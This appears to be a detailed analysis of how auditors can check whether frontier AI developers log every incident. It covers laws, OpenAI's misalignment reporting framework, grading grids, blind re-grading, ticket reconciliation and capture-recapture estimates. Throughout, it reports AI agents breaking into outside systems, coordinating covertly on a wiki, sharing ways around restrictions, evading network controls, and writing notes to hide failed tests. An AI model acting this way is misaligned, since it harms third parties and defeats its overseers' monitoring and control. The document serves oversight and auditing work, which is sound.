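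The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) will require large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year, starting on January 1, 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify, whichever is later. Large frontier developers are companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. The developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. California and New York have no such audit requirement, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

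It is less clear how far the Illinois audit will cover incidents. The auditor checks compliance with "this Section", meaning Section 10 of the Act, but the duty to report incidents to the state is in Section 15. Law firms read the audit's scope differently. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes an audit of the Act's obligations in general, while Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes an audit of the Act's framework requirements, the rules on the safety policy each developer must publish. The wording favours Morrison Foerster's reading. But elsewhere the Act lets developers comply through federal rules only if these require a "substantially equivalent" audit that covers incident reporting, which suggests that the drafters expected the Illinois audit to cover it too.

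Even on the narrow reading, the auditor would examine some incident handling, because the developer must follow its published policy, which must describe how it identifies and responds to "critical safety incidents" and manages catastrophic risks from internal use. The main weakness is the definition of these incidents, most of which involve death, injury or catastrophic harm, so a developer could overlook many near misses and still pass.

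Outsiders may also learn little from the results. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it, but DLA Piper (2026), another law firm, points out that no state body has an explicit right to the unredacted version.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is broader but much weaker. Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed it on September 29, 2026, agreeing to work with an external auditor or evaluator on "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended" (quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026). An auditor with enough access could test detection directly by staging a breach, a method Schuett lists. But the clause doesn't specify how often audits must happen, give auditors a right of access or require publication.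 The accord also names no common auditor or single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, and it is voluntary, as Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) explains.

Under the accord, each company also has an internal team that checks the controls and makes sure problems get fixed. This team would not count as internal audit in the IIA's sense if it managed the fixes itself.

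Internal auditors start out better placed than outside auditors to find unreported incidents. They can return to the same systems all year, learn which teams share which services and build enough trust for engineers to mention something odd. But an executive who can influence their budget or careers can discourage them from looking. An outside auditor can check for this by choosing a sample of raw records, repeating the internal auditors' search on it and reporting any missed events directly to the board.

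## Deciding which events must be logged and how they are graded

Auditors can't look for missing entries until they know which events belong in the incident register. The company's written definitions determine this, so a flaw in them affects every later test. For example, a company that defines incidents only as harm to customers would have no reason to record agents attacking its own network during an evaluation. It could still report a capture rate of 100%, because the rate covers only events that the definition includes.

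### Where a company's definitions leave gaps

A policy can easily leave out near misses by accident, for example by defining an incident as an event that "resulted in" harm. The auditor should look for wording that also covers attempts and potential harm.

Logging rules that use words such as "user", "customer" and "production" can exclude training runs, evaluations and models that only the company's own staff use. All three were involved in the Hugging Face case, where the model that drove the attack was a research prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release. Published guidance can have the same gap. Sidhu and colleagues' section on monitoring covers systems only after deployment, so a company that followed it would need separate rules for events before deployment.

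A company needs some exception for tests. The task in ExploitGym is to break into software, so logging every success would help nobody. But the exception should cover only the targets that the test provides. If an agent scans the company's network during a test, staff should record that in the register.

Events that concern several teams are harder to classify. OpenAI writes that agents' behaviour can take forms that "do not always fit neatly within traditional safety or security incident categories." Suppose the security team logs break-ins by outsiders and the safety team logs harmful answers to users. Neither team would have to log agents leaving notes for one another, because the agents are not outsiders and no user received an answer. Alignment researchers, who study whether models pursue the goals their developers intended, might see why the notes matter but have nowhere to record them.

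An auditor can test for gaps in logging responsibility by writing roughly ten short cases that fall between teams and asking each team separately which ones it would log. If every team expects another to log a case, a real event like it would probably go unrecorded. Overlap is less serious because it may create a duplicate entry, which is easy to fix.

OpenAI plans to avoid the problem by listing behaviours that staff must escalate, with a response for each severity level. Its examples include trying to get round a boundary, coordinating between agents or runs without authorisation, and getting round a third party's security controls. This list would have covered the late-May observation and the June 27 alert without anyone having to decide whether they were safety or security events. The company also needs a category for anything that surprises an experienced engineer, because a list can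 include only behaviour that somebody anticipated.

### OpenAI's standard for reporting misalignment

At first, OpenAI did not disclose its agents' activity on public wikis. Researchers found roughly 17,000 posts on one German wiki that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). OpenAI later said that the activity was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain*. Such events still belong in the register, even though those reasons may justify not publishing them, because when a known behaviour recurs, the earlier fix may have failed or may not have reached every system.

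OpenAI promised a standard for such cases and released it on September 16, 2026, as *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. It defines misalignment as behaviour inconsistent with a model's intended goals, instructions or safety constraints, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. Any employee may flag a case, and investigators then decide how much investigation it needs before publication. OpenAI aims to publish within six business days if the case is ready and within 12 if it needs a minor investigation, but sets no deadline for larger investigations. OpenAI told reporters that the Hugging Face intrusion would have needed a larger investigation, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026).

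This definition is broad enough to include behaviour during training and behaviour that harmed nobody. The six cases OpenAI released with the framework suggest the company reads it this way. In one, an unreleased model added unrelated instructions, including some to disregard its normal constraints, to 27 summaries it used to continue its work. In another, copies of GPT-5.6 Sol in training added instructions to hide mistakes from the user.

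But the framework mainly helps OpenAI decide what to publish. The company will prioritise new mechanisms, meaningful changes in known behaviour and findings that challenge assumptions about safety, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework* (2026). It plans to develop more objective criteria with other developers, researchers, standards bodies and regulators. Under the current priorities, the tenth case of a familiar fault might not be worth publishing, but OpenAI's managers would badly need to know about it. The auditor should therefore check that every flagged case is logged and graded, including those OpenAI keeps private.

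The three investigation tracks sort cases by how much work remains, so they can't replace grades. Staff may understand a serious event within an hour but need weeks to explain a trivial one.

OpenAI treated the 27 summaries as one case, which also suggests a way to count repeated failures. A company could open one entry for each fault in each run and record how many agents or outputs it affected. If the same fault appeared in a later run, staff would open a new entry and link the two. This would keep the register readable without hiding recurring failures.

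### What published definitions would exclude

A company may borrow a published definition, and an auditor may want to use one as a criterion. Most were written for laws, public databases or research projects, so they can work badly inside a company.

The OECD defines an AI incident as an event, circumstance or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. Sidhu and colleagues quote its list of harms: injury to people, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, and harm to property, communities or the environment. The OECD uses "hazard" for events and circumstances that could plausibly lead to an incident.

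The word "plausibly" can cover many kinds of event. The OECD runs a monitor that collects news about AI incidents and hazards, and warns readers not to treat its entries as official views. One entry, *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), says that dissolving the team that monitored catastrophic risks plausibly makes future incidents more likely, because OpenAI loses that oversight. That may be true, but a company that logged hazards in this sense would also have to log its own reorganisations.

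*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) defines an incident by its effects, as an event that caused real-world harm or could have caused harm but did not. It separates incidents from the conditions that make them possible. In the example of the agent with the stray password, the password in the template is a hazard, which becomes a "situation" once it is exposed to an external environment, such as an agent that can use it. A login attempt is then a near miss if it fails, or if it succeeds but harms nobody. A company that counts broken security boundaries would call the successful login an incident. Either label works, since both put the event in the register.

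Wei and Heim don't claim that their definition is ready for practical use. A definition based on effects could miss a model that hides mistakes during training, because there may be no real user to mislead and so nobody the event could have harmed. The event still matters because the model might do the same after release. A company that uses an effects-based definition should therefore add a list of behaviours like the one OpenAI plans.

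Two other definitions are narrower. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) defines an incident as an event in which the use of AI agents directly or indirectly causes harm. The AIAAIC Repository, a public collection of AI incidents and controversies, covers potential harm but includes only events that have become public.

| Definition | What a register using it would leave out |
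|---|---|
| OECD, incident | Failed attacks, and broken boundaries that harmed nobody |
| OECD, hazard | Very little, but staff could not realistically log everything it includes |
| Wei and Heim | A stray password that no agent has tried, outsiders' attacks on the model, and perhaps deception in training |
| Ezell and colleagues | Near misses, and harm from systems that are not agents |
| AIAAIC | Every event that the company has kept private |

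Taxonomies, which sort incidents into categories, can exclude events less visibly. If an online form requires a category and none fits, an engineer may abandon the report or choose a misleading category. Sidhu and colleagues review several taxonomies. One, Goals, Methods, and Failures, sorts events by the system's purpose, the technology it used and the technical fault that caused the failure. The AI Harm Framework from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a US research centre, sorts them by type of harm, including harm that may still occur. A third, from the MIT AI Risk Repository, sorts them by the entity responsible, whether it acted intentionally, and the timing.

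The responders on June 27 would have struggled with the first two, because they didn't yet know which technical fault mattered or what harm might follow. They could at least have recorded that AI agents were responsible and that the event happened before any release. A register should let staff save an entry with the cause and harm marked "unknown". The auditor should also check how many entries fall under "other". Sidhu and colleagues point out that a technology-based taxonomy from before the transformer, the design behind current language models, would put most incidents in that category.

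### A grid for grading events

Giving an event a low grade can hide it almost as well as leaving it out of the log, because the grade usually determines who is told and how quickly. If the company grades only by actual harm, every near miss will look trivial. A better grade also accounts for the harm that could have occurred and the number of safeguards that remained to prevent it.

The grid below is an illustration, not an industry standard. "Minor" harm means inconvenience or small losses. "Serious" harm means injury, loss of confidential data or a break-in at one organisation. "Severe" harm means deaths or an attack on systems that many organisations depend on.

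| Potential harm | Two or more safeguards left | One left | None left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Low | Low | Medium |
| Serious | Low | Medium | High |
| Severe | Medium | High | Critical |

Actual harm then sets a minimum grade of Medium if the harm is minor, High if serious and Critical if severe. Potential harm means the worst outcome an informed person would consider realistic at the time, not the worst imaginable.

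Staff should count a safeguard only if it is independent of the others and they have confirmed that it was working. Two locks that open with the same password count as one. OpenAI drew a similar lesson from the intrusion, writing that its security controls must be independent of one another.

Three invented events show how the grid works:

- **A misdirected contract.** An office agent attaches one customer's confidential contract to an email for another customer. The email bounces because the address contains a typing error. Nobody suffered harm, but the potential harm was serious and only luck prevented it, so the grade is High.
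- **A note in training.** A model in training writes a note telling later copies to hide a failed test. If the model did this in real work, the company might release insecure software that exposed confidential data. Staff rerun all its tests themselves, and a separate team reviews the code before release. With serious potential harm and two safeguards left, the grade is Low. If both checks relied on the model's own summaries, they would count as one and the grade would be Medium.
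- **The cancelled rooms.** An agent that handles hotel bookings cancels 30 rooms by mistake. A limit on cancellations stops it, and staff who review its work each hour would have caught it next. The grid gives Low, but some guests have already paid for rooms elsewhere. This minor harm raises the grade to Medium.

The June 27 alert deserved a grade of at least High. The responders knew of no actual harm, but agents taking a hacking test were moving through OpenAI's network, so a break-in was a realistic outcome. The agents had already found a way to communicate outside their separate environments, which left the controls that blocked internet access as the next safeguard. Agents had got round those controls in May, and a check on June 27 might have revealed this. Responders who assumed that the controls worked could have counted one safeguard and chosen Medium, but without a check the count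 is zero and the grade is High. A reviewer who also considered an attack on widely used outside systems realistic would choose Critical.

The grid still depends on judgement, so a manager who wants a lower grade can assume a milder outcome or count an extra safeguard. The auditor should ask for evidence for each safeguard counted, such as a log showing that a firewall blocked the agent's traffic. The register should also keep every earlier grade, with the name of the person who changed it and the reason.

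### Blind re-grading

Auditors can test for downgrading by having people who don't know the original grades regrade a sample of events. The sample should include dismissed alerts and closed tickets as well as entries in the register, because a manager may have decided that an event did not need to be logged.

The reviewers receive the written criteria and the facts that staff knew, or could easily have checked, when they made the decision. The auditors remove the original grade, the names of the people involved and everything that happened later. A reviewer who knows that the agents later broke into Hugging Face will find it hard to grade the June 27 alert fairly. The auditors should also write the event descriptions themselves from the original records. If the audited team describes the agents as "sharing notes" and leaves out the port sweep, the reviewers may repeat the team's mistake.

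At least two reviewers should assess events separately. For example, each could look at the same 50 events and decide which belong in the incident register. If they often disagree with each other, the criteria are probably unclear, and a difference from the company's grade is weak evidence that the company got it wrong.

| | Second reviewer: reportable | Second reviewer: not reportable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
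| First reviewer: reportable | 18 | 7 | 25 |
| First reviewer: not reportable | 5 | 20 | 25 |
| Total | 23 | 27 | 50 |

The two reviewers agree on 38 of the 50 events, or 0.76. Some of that agreement would happen by chance. The first reviewer calls 50% of the events reportable and the second calls 46% reportable. If their decisions were unrelated, both would say "reportable" for 0.50 × 0.46 = 0.23 of the events and "not reportable" for 0.50 × 0.54 = 0.27. Chance agreement is therefore 0.50.

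Cohen's kappa measures how far the reviewers got from chance agreement towards perfect agreement:

kappa = (0.76 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.52

The reviewers got some common guidance from the criteria but still disagreed about nearly a quarter of the events. The estimate is also rough because it is based on only 50 events, and its approximate 95% confidence interval is 0.28 to 0.76.

The 12 disputed events are more useful to the auditor than the kappa. If nine of them come from training runs, the company probably needs to rewrite the part of its definition that covers training runs. The disputes also make the capture rate uncertain. Both reviewers call 18 events reportable, and only one reviewer calls the other 12 reportable. If the register contains 15 of the 18 agreed events and none of the disputed ones, the capture rate in the sample is 83% when only agreed events are counted and 50% when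 disputed events are included. Reporting only one of these figures would hide the uncertainty.

Kappa measures whether the reviewers agree, not whether they are right. If the criteria omit near misses, two careful reviewers can agree perfectly and leave them all out. Kappa can also be low when reportable events are rare. For example, two reviewers of 50 events might agree that one is reportable and 45 are not, and disagree on the other four, with each marking two as reportable. They would agree on 92% of the events, but kappa would be only 0.29. The auditors should therefore include many borderline and potentially serious events in the sample.

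Most importantly, kappa does not show the direction of the disagreements. Suppose the same table compared one blind reviewer with the company's original decisions. The reviewer would call seven events reportable that the company had rejected, and reject five that the company had accepted. This is no sign of downgrading, because chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about 77% of the time. If the company had instead rejected all 12 disputed events and the reviewer had accepted them, kappa would be slightly higher, at 0.55. Chance would produce a split that one-sided only about once in 2,000 tries, so the auditor would have good evidence that the company was applying a stricter test than its written criteria. The auditor would still need interviews and messages to find out whether staff did this deliberately.

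### Whether the law should require near-miss reports

A company can log near misses without telling anyone outside, and whether the law should require it to report them to an authority is disputed. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief that the research organisation GovAI published on September 18, 2026, recommends mandatory reporting of near misses and of incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use. Its main example is the Hugging Face intrusion, which state officials said did not meet California's threshold for mandatory reporting. The brief points out that the public has learned of recent incidents only through independent researchers, government evaluators, and disclosures by AI developers and the companies that agents attacked.

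The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, favours a narrower duty. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) accepts that near misses and early warnings can be relevant to safety, but argues that voluntary sharing generally suits them better. The forum's members have had an agreement for such sharing since March 2025. The forum warns that broad legal definitions would produce so many reports that authorities would miss the important ones, and that companies would share less if sharing could trigger a legal duty to report.

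The forum gives no data on how many reports would be too many, and its members would bear the burden of a wider duty. It also published the brief in May, before the intrusion. But its concern about discouraging candour has some independent support. Wei and Heim reviewed reporting systems in nine safety-critical industries and found that few combine learning from events with punishing those responsible, because people who fear a fine are less likely to volunteer information. GovAI proposes piloting "safe harbor" arrangements, which would give companies some legal protection for reporting early and candidly.

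GovAI has the stronger case on serious near misses, because voluntary sharing lets a company withhold the events that would embarrass it most, which may be the ones other developers need to know about. The forum's argument works better for minor events, since an authority could not usefully read every report. A duty to report only near misses graded High or Critical would address both concerns, but it would also give companies a reason to grade events lower, so auditors would need to check for under-grading.

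Both approaches depend on the company's own register, so neither would have brought the late-May observation to outsiders if the team that made it never told anyone responsible for reporting.

Logging too many events can also overwhelm the company's own staff. Suppose monitors flag 3,000 minor events a month and staff spend 20 minutes on each. This takes 1,000 hours, or the full working time of about six people. If the events come from 150 underlying faults and staff open one entry per fault, the work falls to 50 hours. The company could also give each Low event one line in a short log and require full entries only for events graded Medium or higher. A manager could then hide an event by grading it Low, so auditors should take a large part of their blind re-grading sample from the short log.

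## Checking the register against independent records

To find events that staff never entered in the incident register, the auditor takes records that the incident team doesn't control, picks out the events that meet the company's written definition of an incident, and looks for each one in the register. For example, if engineers revoked a password on March 3 because an agent had copied it, the register should have an entry for that event. If it doesn't, the auditor can ask the engineers why nobody reported it.

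The test works only if the records are independent of the register. A spreadsheet that the safety team fills in from the register would match it even if the register omitted incidents. An outage ticket is much better, because an engineer whose server has crashed will open one to get it running again, without considering whether the crash was a safety matter.

### Where else events leave traces

An AI developer has many such records, most of them outside the safety team.

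| Record | An event it could reveal | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Security alerts, including dismissed ones | An agent scans the company's network | One event may set off hundreds of alerts |
| Outage tickets | Agents overload a shared server | Engineers may describe only the repair |
| Credential revocations | An agent uses a password it found | Most revocations are routine, for example when someone leaves |
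| Halted training or evaluation runs | A model's behaviour worries a researcher | Researchers also stop runs to save money or fix bugs |
| Rollbacks to an earlier model | A new model gives users dangerous instructions | The release note may mention only "quality" |
| Notices to and from vendors | An agent exploits a flaw in bought software | The notice may sit in one engineer's mailbox |
| User complaints | An agent deletes a customer's files | Support staff may close the case with a refund |
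| Outside researchers' reports | Agents post on other people's websites | The agents may belong to another company |

According to OpenAI, the agents' takeover of Artifactory left several of these traces in early July, including an outage and revoked credentials. An auditor who began with the outage ticket and asked what had overloaded the server could have found the agents' message board.

Dismissed alerts deserve particular attention. In its report on an agent that got round network restrictions on September 20, OpenAI admitted that it had misread some alerts. According to Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*, OpenAI sometimes took an agent's failure to get the information it requested as a sign that the agent had not reached the outside world, although its requests had gone out. An auditor who looked only at confirmed alerts would have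 missed these cases.

Most of the work is filtering out routine records. Suppose a company revoked 600 credentials in a year. The auditor uses a simple script to match 540 of them to staff departures and scheduled password changes, then reads the remaining 60 records. Ten involve an agent using a credential it should not have had. If the register contains four of those ten, the auditor has found six unlogged events in a few days.

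The person who decides whether a record describes a reportable event should do so before looking at the register. Otherwise they may assume that an event with no entry was too minor to need one.

Matching records to entries takes care, because two teams may describe the same event in different words. For example, the OECD's public monitor of AI incidents has at least three entries about a case in which OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki between May and July 2026. *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection* (2026) dates the start to May 2023, while *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* (2026) puts it in spring 2024. A third entry, *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* (2026), combines the case with the attack on Hugging Face. All three summaries are labelled "AI generated". An auditor who matched by date would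 find no entry for the real event and two for events that never happened. It is safer to match on several details, such as the system, the account and the number of edits, and to have a person check every doubtful pair.

### Whether the ticket list is complete

Outage and security tickets are useful only if the auditor has all of them. Auditors in IT service management routinely face this problem because they usually choose their sample from a list that the audited team supplies. If the list omits embarrassing tickets, even a random sample of it will miss them.

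Auditors ask for an extract directly from the ticketing system, and either run the query themselves or watch an administrator run it. They record the query text, the account that ran it, the time and the number of rows returned. They do not accept a spreadsheet that someone has edited, because they cannot tell which rows that person removed.

The query itself can leave out tickets. Many systems restrict security tickets to a few people, so an extract from an ordinary account may omit them without warning. Some systems also cap the size of an export, so a file with exactly 10,000 rows is probably incomplete. Dates cause subtler gaps. A ticket opened at 18:00 on June 30 in San Francisco has a timestamp of 01:00 on July 1 in UTC. If the auditor takes the second quarter's extract in UTC and the third quarter's in local time, that ticket will appear in neither. The auditor also needs to know whether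 the query filters by the date a ticket was opened, changed or closed.

Most ticketing systems number tickets in order, so gaps in the sequence are a cheap test. Suppose the year's tickets run from 4001 to 5200. That is 1,200 numbers, but the extract has 1,164 rows. The auditor asks an administrator to account for the other 36:

| Explanation | Tickets | What the auditor does next |
|---|---|---|
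| Staff merged them into other tickets | 14 | Checks that each pair really described one event |
| The account could not see them | 9 | Repeats the extract with full access |
| Someone opened a form and never submitted it | 8 | Confirms this in the system's own log |
| Someone deleted them | 5 | Finds out who and when, and recovers the text from a backup |

The five deleted tickets may be harmless duplicates. The merged tickets can matter more, because merging looks like routine tidying-up. If an engineer merges "agent created an administrator account" into "package store is slow", the surviving ticket may keep the second ticket's title and grade.

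Sequence numbers don't help if someone changed a ticket's contents or category rather than deleting it. An auditor can take the same extract twice, a month apart, and compare the two. The auditor can also collect ticket numbers from another source, such as engineers' chat messages, and check that each one is in the extract.

Outside investigators need similar checks on the data a company gives them. While investigating the Hugging Face intrusion, METR (2026) told OpenAI in an early report that there were gaps in the data it had received, and OpenAI supplied a fuller set of transcripts on August 15 and 16. An investigator who accepted the first set might have drawn confident conclusions from incomplete evidence.

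Even a complete ticket list omits events for which nobody opened a ticket, which may include the late-May observation of the message board.

### Estimating how many events both lists missed

Once the auditor has a second list of events, they can use the overlap between the two lists to estimate how many events are on neither. Ecologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to count fish in a lake. They catch and mark some fish, release them, and later catch a second batch. If 40% of the second batch have marks, the first catch probably included about 40% of all the fish.

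Suppose the register has 40 events for the year. The auditor searches other records and finds 30 events, of which 12 (40%) are also in the register. If the register contains the same share of all events, the total is 40 × 30 / 12 = 100.

This simple calculation tends to come out too high when the overlap is small. The Chapman formula corrects for most of that:

N = (40 + 1) × (30 + 1) / (12 + 1) − 1 ≈ 97

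By this estimate, the register holds 40 of 97 events, a capture rate of about 41%. The two lists together contain 58 different events (40 + 30 − 12), so about 39 are on neither list.

With only 12 events in common, the estimate is rough. An approximate 95% confidence interval for the total runs from 65 to 129, which puts the capture rate between 31% and 62%. The board should see that range and be told that the auditor has found and can name 18 of the missing events, so those 18 do not depend on the estimate.

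The calculation depends on four assumptions:

- Both lists cover the same period and the same environments, and use the same definition of an event.
- Every item on both lists is a real event that belongs in the register.
- The auditor has matched the lists correctly. If three of the 12 matches were wrong and only nine events were in both, the estimated total would be 126. If the auditor had overlooked three matches and the true overlap was 15, it would be 78.
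- An event's chance of being on one list doesn't depend on whether it is on the other.

The last assumption is the most likely to fail. Serious events tend to reach both lists, since an agent that breaks into a server may set off alerts, crash something and frighten an engineer into reporting it. A minor event may do none of these. The overlap then consists largely of serious events, which makes the register look more complete than it is.

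Suppose the company really had 140 events, 20 of them serious. The register contains 80% of the serious events and 20% of the minor ones. The auditor's search finds half of the serious events and a sixth of the minor ones. Within each group, the two lists are independent.

| | All events | In the register | Found independently | In both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious | 20 | 16 | 10 | 8 |
| Minor | 120 | 24 | 20 | 4 |
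| Total | 140 | 40 | 30 | 12 |

The two lists and their overlap are the same size as before, so the formula again gives 97, but the true number of events is 140 and the true capture rate is 29%. Serious events make up a seventh of the 140 but two-thirds of the overlap.

The auditor can reduce this error by making a separate estimate for each group. The Chapman formula gives about 20 serious events and 104 minor ones, or 124 in total. This total is closer to 140, but the estimate for minor events is based on an overlap of four events and could easily be wrong by 60.

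The formula can also overestimate the total. If engineers think that a security ticket makes a register entry unnecessary, events on the auditor's list will be less likely to be in the register, and the overlap will shrink. If the ticketing software copies some tickets into the register automatically, the overlap will grow regardless of how well staff report. The auditor should ask about both possibilities before applying the formula.

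The best protection is to make one of the lists a random sample. If every event has the same chance of being on the auditor's list, the register's bias towards serious events no longer matters. Outage tickets and alerts can't provide such a sample, but a random sample of raw agent transcripts comes closer, as long as reviewers can recognise the events in it.

No version of the formula can count events that had no chance of reaching either list. If a company doesn't log what its agents write on outside websites, and no employee happens to look, any events there will be missing from both lists and so from the estimate.

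### The German wiki that outsiders found

Outsiders can sometimes find such events. Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen found that OpenAI's agents had used DseWiki, a German wiki, as a message board. The agents shared answers to a timed research task and ways around their restrictions. The four researchers described the case on September 4, 2026, in collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*. According to the Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color, they counted 14,666 edits to 4,584 pages by 3,103 agents between May 11 and July 2.

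The researchers' website gives higher figures for the same case, with about 17,000 edits on DseWiki and more than 3,700 names that agents gave themselves. The researchers have updated their report, so the lower figures may come from an earlier version. The start date varies too, because agents tried to edit a different wiki on May 11 but first succeeded in editing DseWiki on May 24. Names are an imperfect way to count agents, since one agent could use several.

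The researchers went looking for agents after the Hugging Face intrusion. According to their appendix, which Willison quotes, they asked the language model Kimi K3 what kinds of software an agent with read-only web access might still be able to write to. Its answer included early wikis, and a further question produced the name of the software that DseWiki seems to run on. DseWiki's logs are public, and the researchers could rebuild most of the deleted pages from its edit history.

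The researchers had several reasons to attribute the edits to OpenAI. About half of the agents chose names that suggested a link with the company, such as "OpenAIResearcher", and 98.5% of the edits came from Microsoft Azure, a cloud service that OpenAI uses. Within minutes of many edits, a tool that ChatGPT uses to fetch web pages requested the same pages. No single piece of this evidence is conclusive, since anyone can choose a name or rent a server from Azure, but together it is strong, and OpenAI later acknowledged the incident. The researchers could not see the agents' reasoning and don't know whether the task was part of training or an evaluation.

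OpenAI's staff seem to have known about the wiki 75 days before the case became public. Visits from 13 internet addresses registered to OpenAI began on June 21 and looked like a person browsing the pages. The researchers attribute another 42 addresses to employees because the visits from them followed a similar pattern. The agents stopped editing on June 22, apart from a brief return on July 1 and 2.

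It is less clear who at OpenAI knew. *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*, the Reuters article by Seetharaman and Satter that broke the story, reported that officials had known for weeks. Those officials may have learned of it only in August, in which case whoever visited the wiki in June may not have told them. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) pointed out that OpenAI's public statement did not say what the company had known or when. An OpenAI spokesperson told Reuters that the activity was unrelated to the Hugging Face incident and would not have belonged in the report on it.

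An internal auditor could probably settle the question from two days of records. If staff shut the agents down on June 22, the system that schedules OpenAI's runs should show a halted run, and somebody must have decided to halt it. The auditor would then look for the event in the register. It may not be there even if everyone acted in good faith, because OpenAI has said it historically treated misalignment "largely as a research question", in a statement quoted by SiliconANGLE. The only internal account might be in a researcher's notes, though OpenAI did eventually send the European Commission an incident report on the case.

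The wiki's moderator noticed the edits on June 2, 19 days before the first visits from OpenAI's addresses, and began cleaning them up. It is unclear whether the moderator could tell whose agents had made them. A developer can't count on people to complain if they think they are dealing with ordinary spam.

After the report was published, other people quickly found more sites. Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent researcher, had his own AI agent search the data for odd names and phrases that the agents reused. He belongs to a group of volunteers who say they have traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites (Axios, *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web*, 2026). Much of this is unconfirmed, and the volunteers haven't linked most of the sites to any company. Some finds came from the sites' own logs. For example, a public log showed that agents had requested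 one page on Vanderbilt University's website tens of thousands of times (Nolan, *OpenAI's rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*, 2026). In October, the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported that agents it attributes to OpenAI had edited its wikis and attacked a note-taking tool it hosts. *OpenAI-Agenten in Wikipedia* (Januschewsky, 2026), an AI consultant's account of the case, points out that Wikimedia, not OpenAI, made the discovery.

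An auditor inside the company can check whether each confirmed find was in the register before the outsiders published it. Putting the outsiders' list into the Chapman formula would be a mistake, though, because outsiders can see only what agents leave in public, and those who search for phrases from one case will mostly find more cases like it. The auditor can use the list to identify events the register missed, but not to estimate what share it missed.

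Outsiders also miss serious events. OpenAI's own review of its models' activity revealed on August 11 that an agent had gained unauthorised access to an Australian health services portal on June 18, according to Mediafax. In September, OpenAI said its wider review had found nothing that matched the Hugging Face intrusion in severity or scale, TechSpot reported. A month later, the company disclosed four more incidents. It rated two of them "critical" and had not discovered or disclosed them until months after they happened, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026). An auditor therefore can't assume that the worst events always reach the register on their own.

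Before the wiki story broke, the US congressman Greg Casar (2026) asked OpenAI how many times in the past year an internally deployed model had acted outside its authorised boundary. In a letter of September 2, he complained that OpenAI had not answered. Its reply mentioned "earlier training and evaluation activities in May and June 2026" in a footnote, without describing or counting them. OpenAI may have had legal reasons for saying so little, but it may also have been unable to give a number, which a company with a complete register could do in an afternoon. Mint's *OpenAI Warns of Rogue AI Agents Targeting Over 100 Organisations* reports that by early October OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents and was reviewing about 50 petabytes of data, a task it expected to take months.

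### Why securities filings are not a register

Companies listed on US stock exchanges publish regular reports for investors, and can face lawsuits if the reports are misleading. An auditor might hope to use these reports as another independent list of incidents. *The AI incident disclosure shadow* (Chincholikar and Chawla, 2026) tested how many incidents appear in them.

The researchers began with 1,389 incidents from 2019 to 2026 in the AI Incident Database, which draws on media reports. They could link 307 of these to 21 companies listed in the United States, mainly Alphabet, Meta, Tesla and Microsoft. For each linked incident, they searched the company's annual, quarterly and current reports from the following 12 months.

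| Strongest mention in the filings | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Describes the specific incident | 4 | 1.3% |
| Mentions only a legal consequence, such as a lawsuit | 3 | 1.0% |
| Discusses the same kind of technology or harm in general terms | 278 | 90.6% |
| Nothing related | 22 | 7.2% |

After re-examination, one of the three legal cases moved into the first row, bringing the total to five specific descriptions. The general language was often loosely relevant, since only 84 of the 278 incidents had filings that matched both the technology and the type of harm. To check their search, the researchers read in full every relevant filing for 40 of the incidents and found no description they had missed.

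The companies were not necessarily hiding anything. Under US securities law, an event's importance generally depends on whether a reasonable investor would consider it important, and most AI incidents cost a company the size of Alphabet very little. The incidents that did appear usually involved large sums or legal proceedings. Zillow, a property website, reported charges of about $304 million for closing the business in which an algorithm set the prices it paid for homes. General Motors reported $478 million for restructuring Cruise, its self-driving car company. Chincholikar and Chawla write that "securities filings are not incident registers". No general US rule required companies to report AI incidents during the period, and filings mostly describe what might go wrong in future.

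The study probably provides little evidence about near misses or events during training, because its starting list contains only incidents that became public. It also excluded 243 incidents because they involved private companies, so it doesn't show how privately held AI developers would behave if they had to file such reports.

An auditor can still check that every incident a company describes to investors in its filings is also in its register. A missing entry would be a serious finding. If the filings don't mention an incident, that is no evidence that it didn't happen.

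## Searching raw records for events nobody reported

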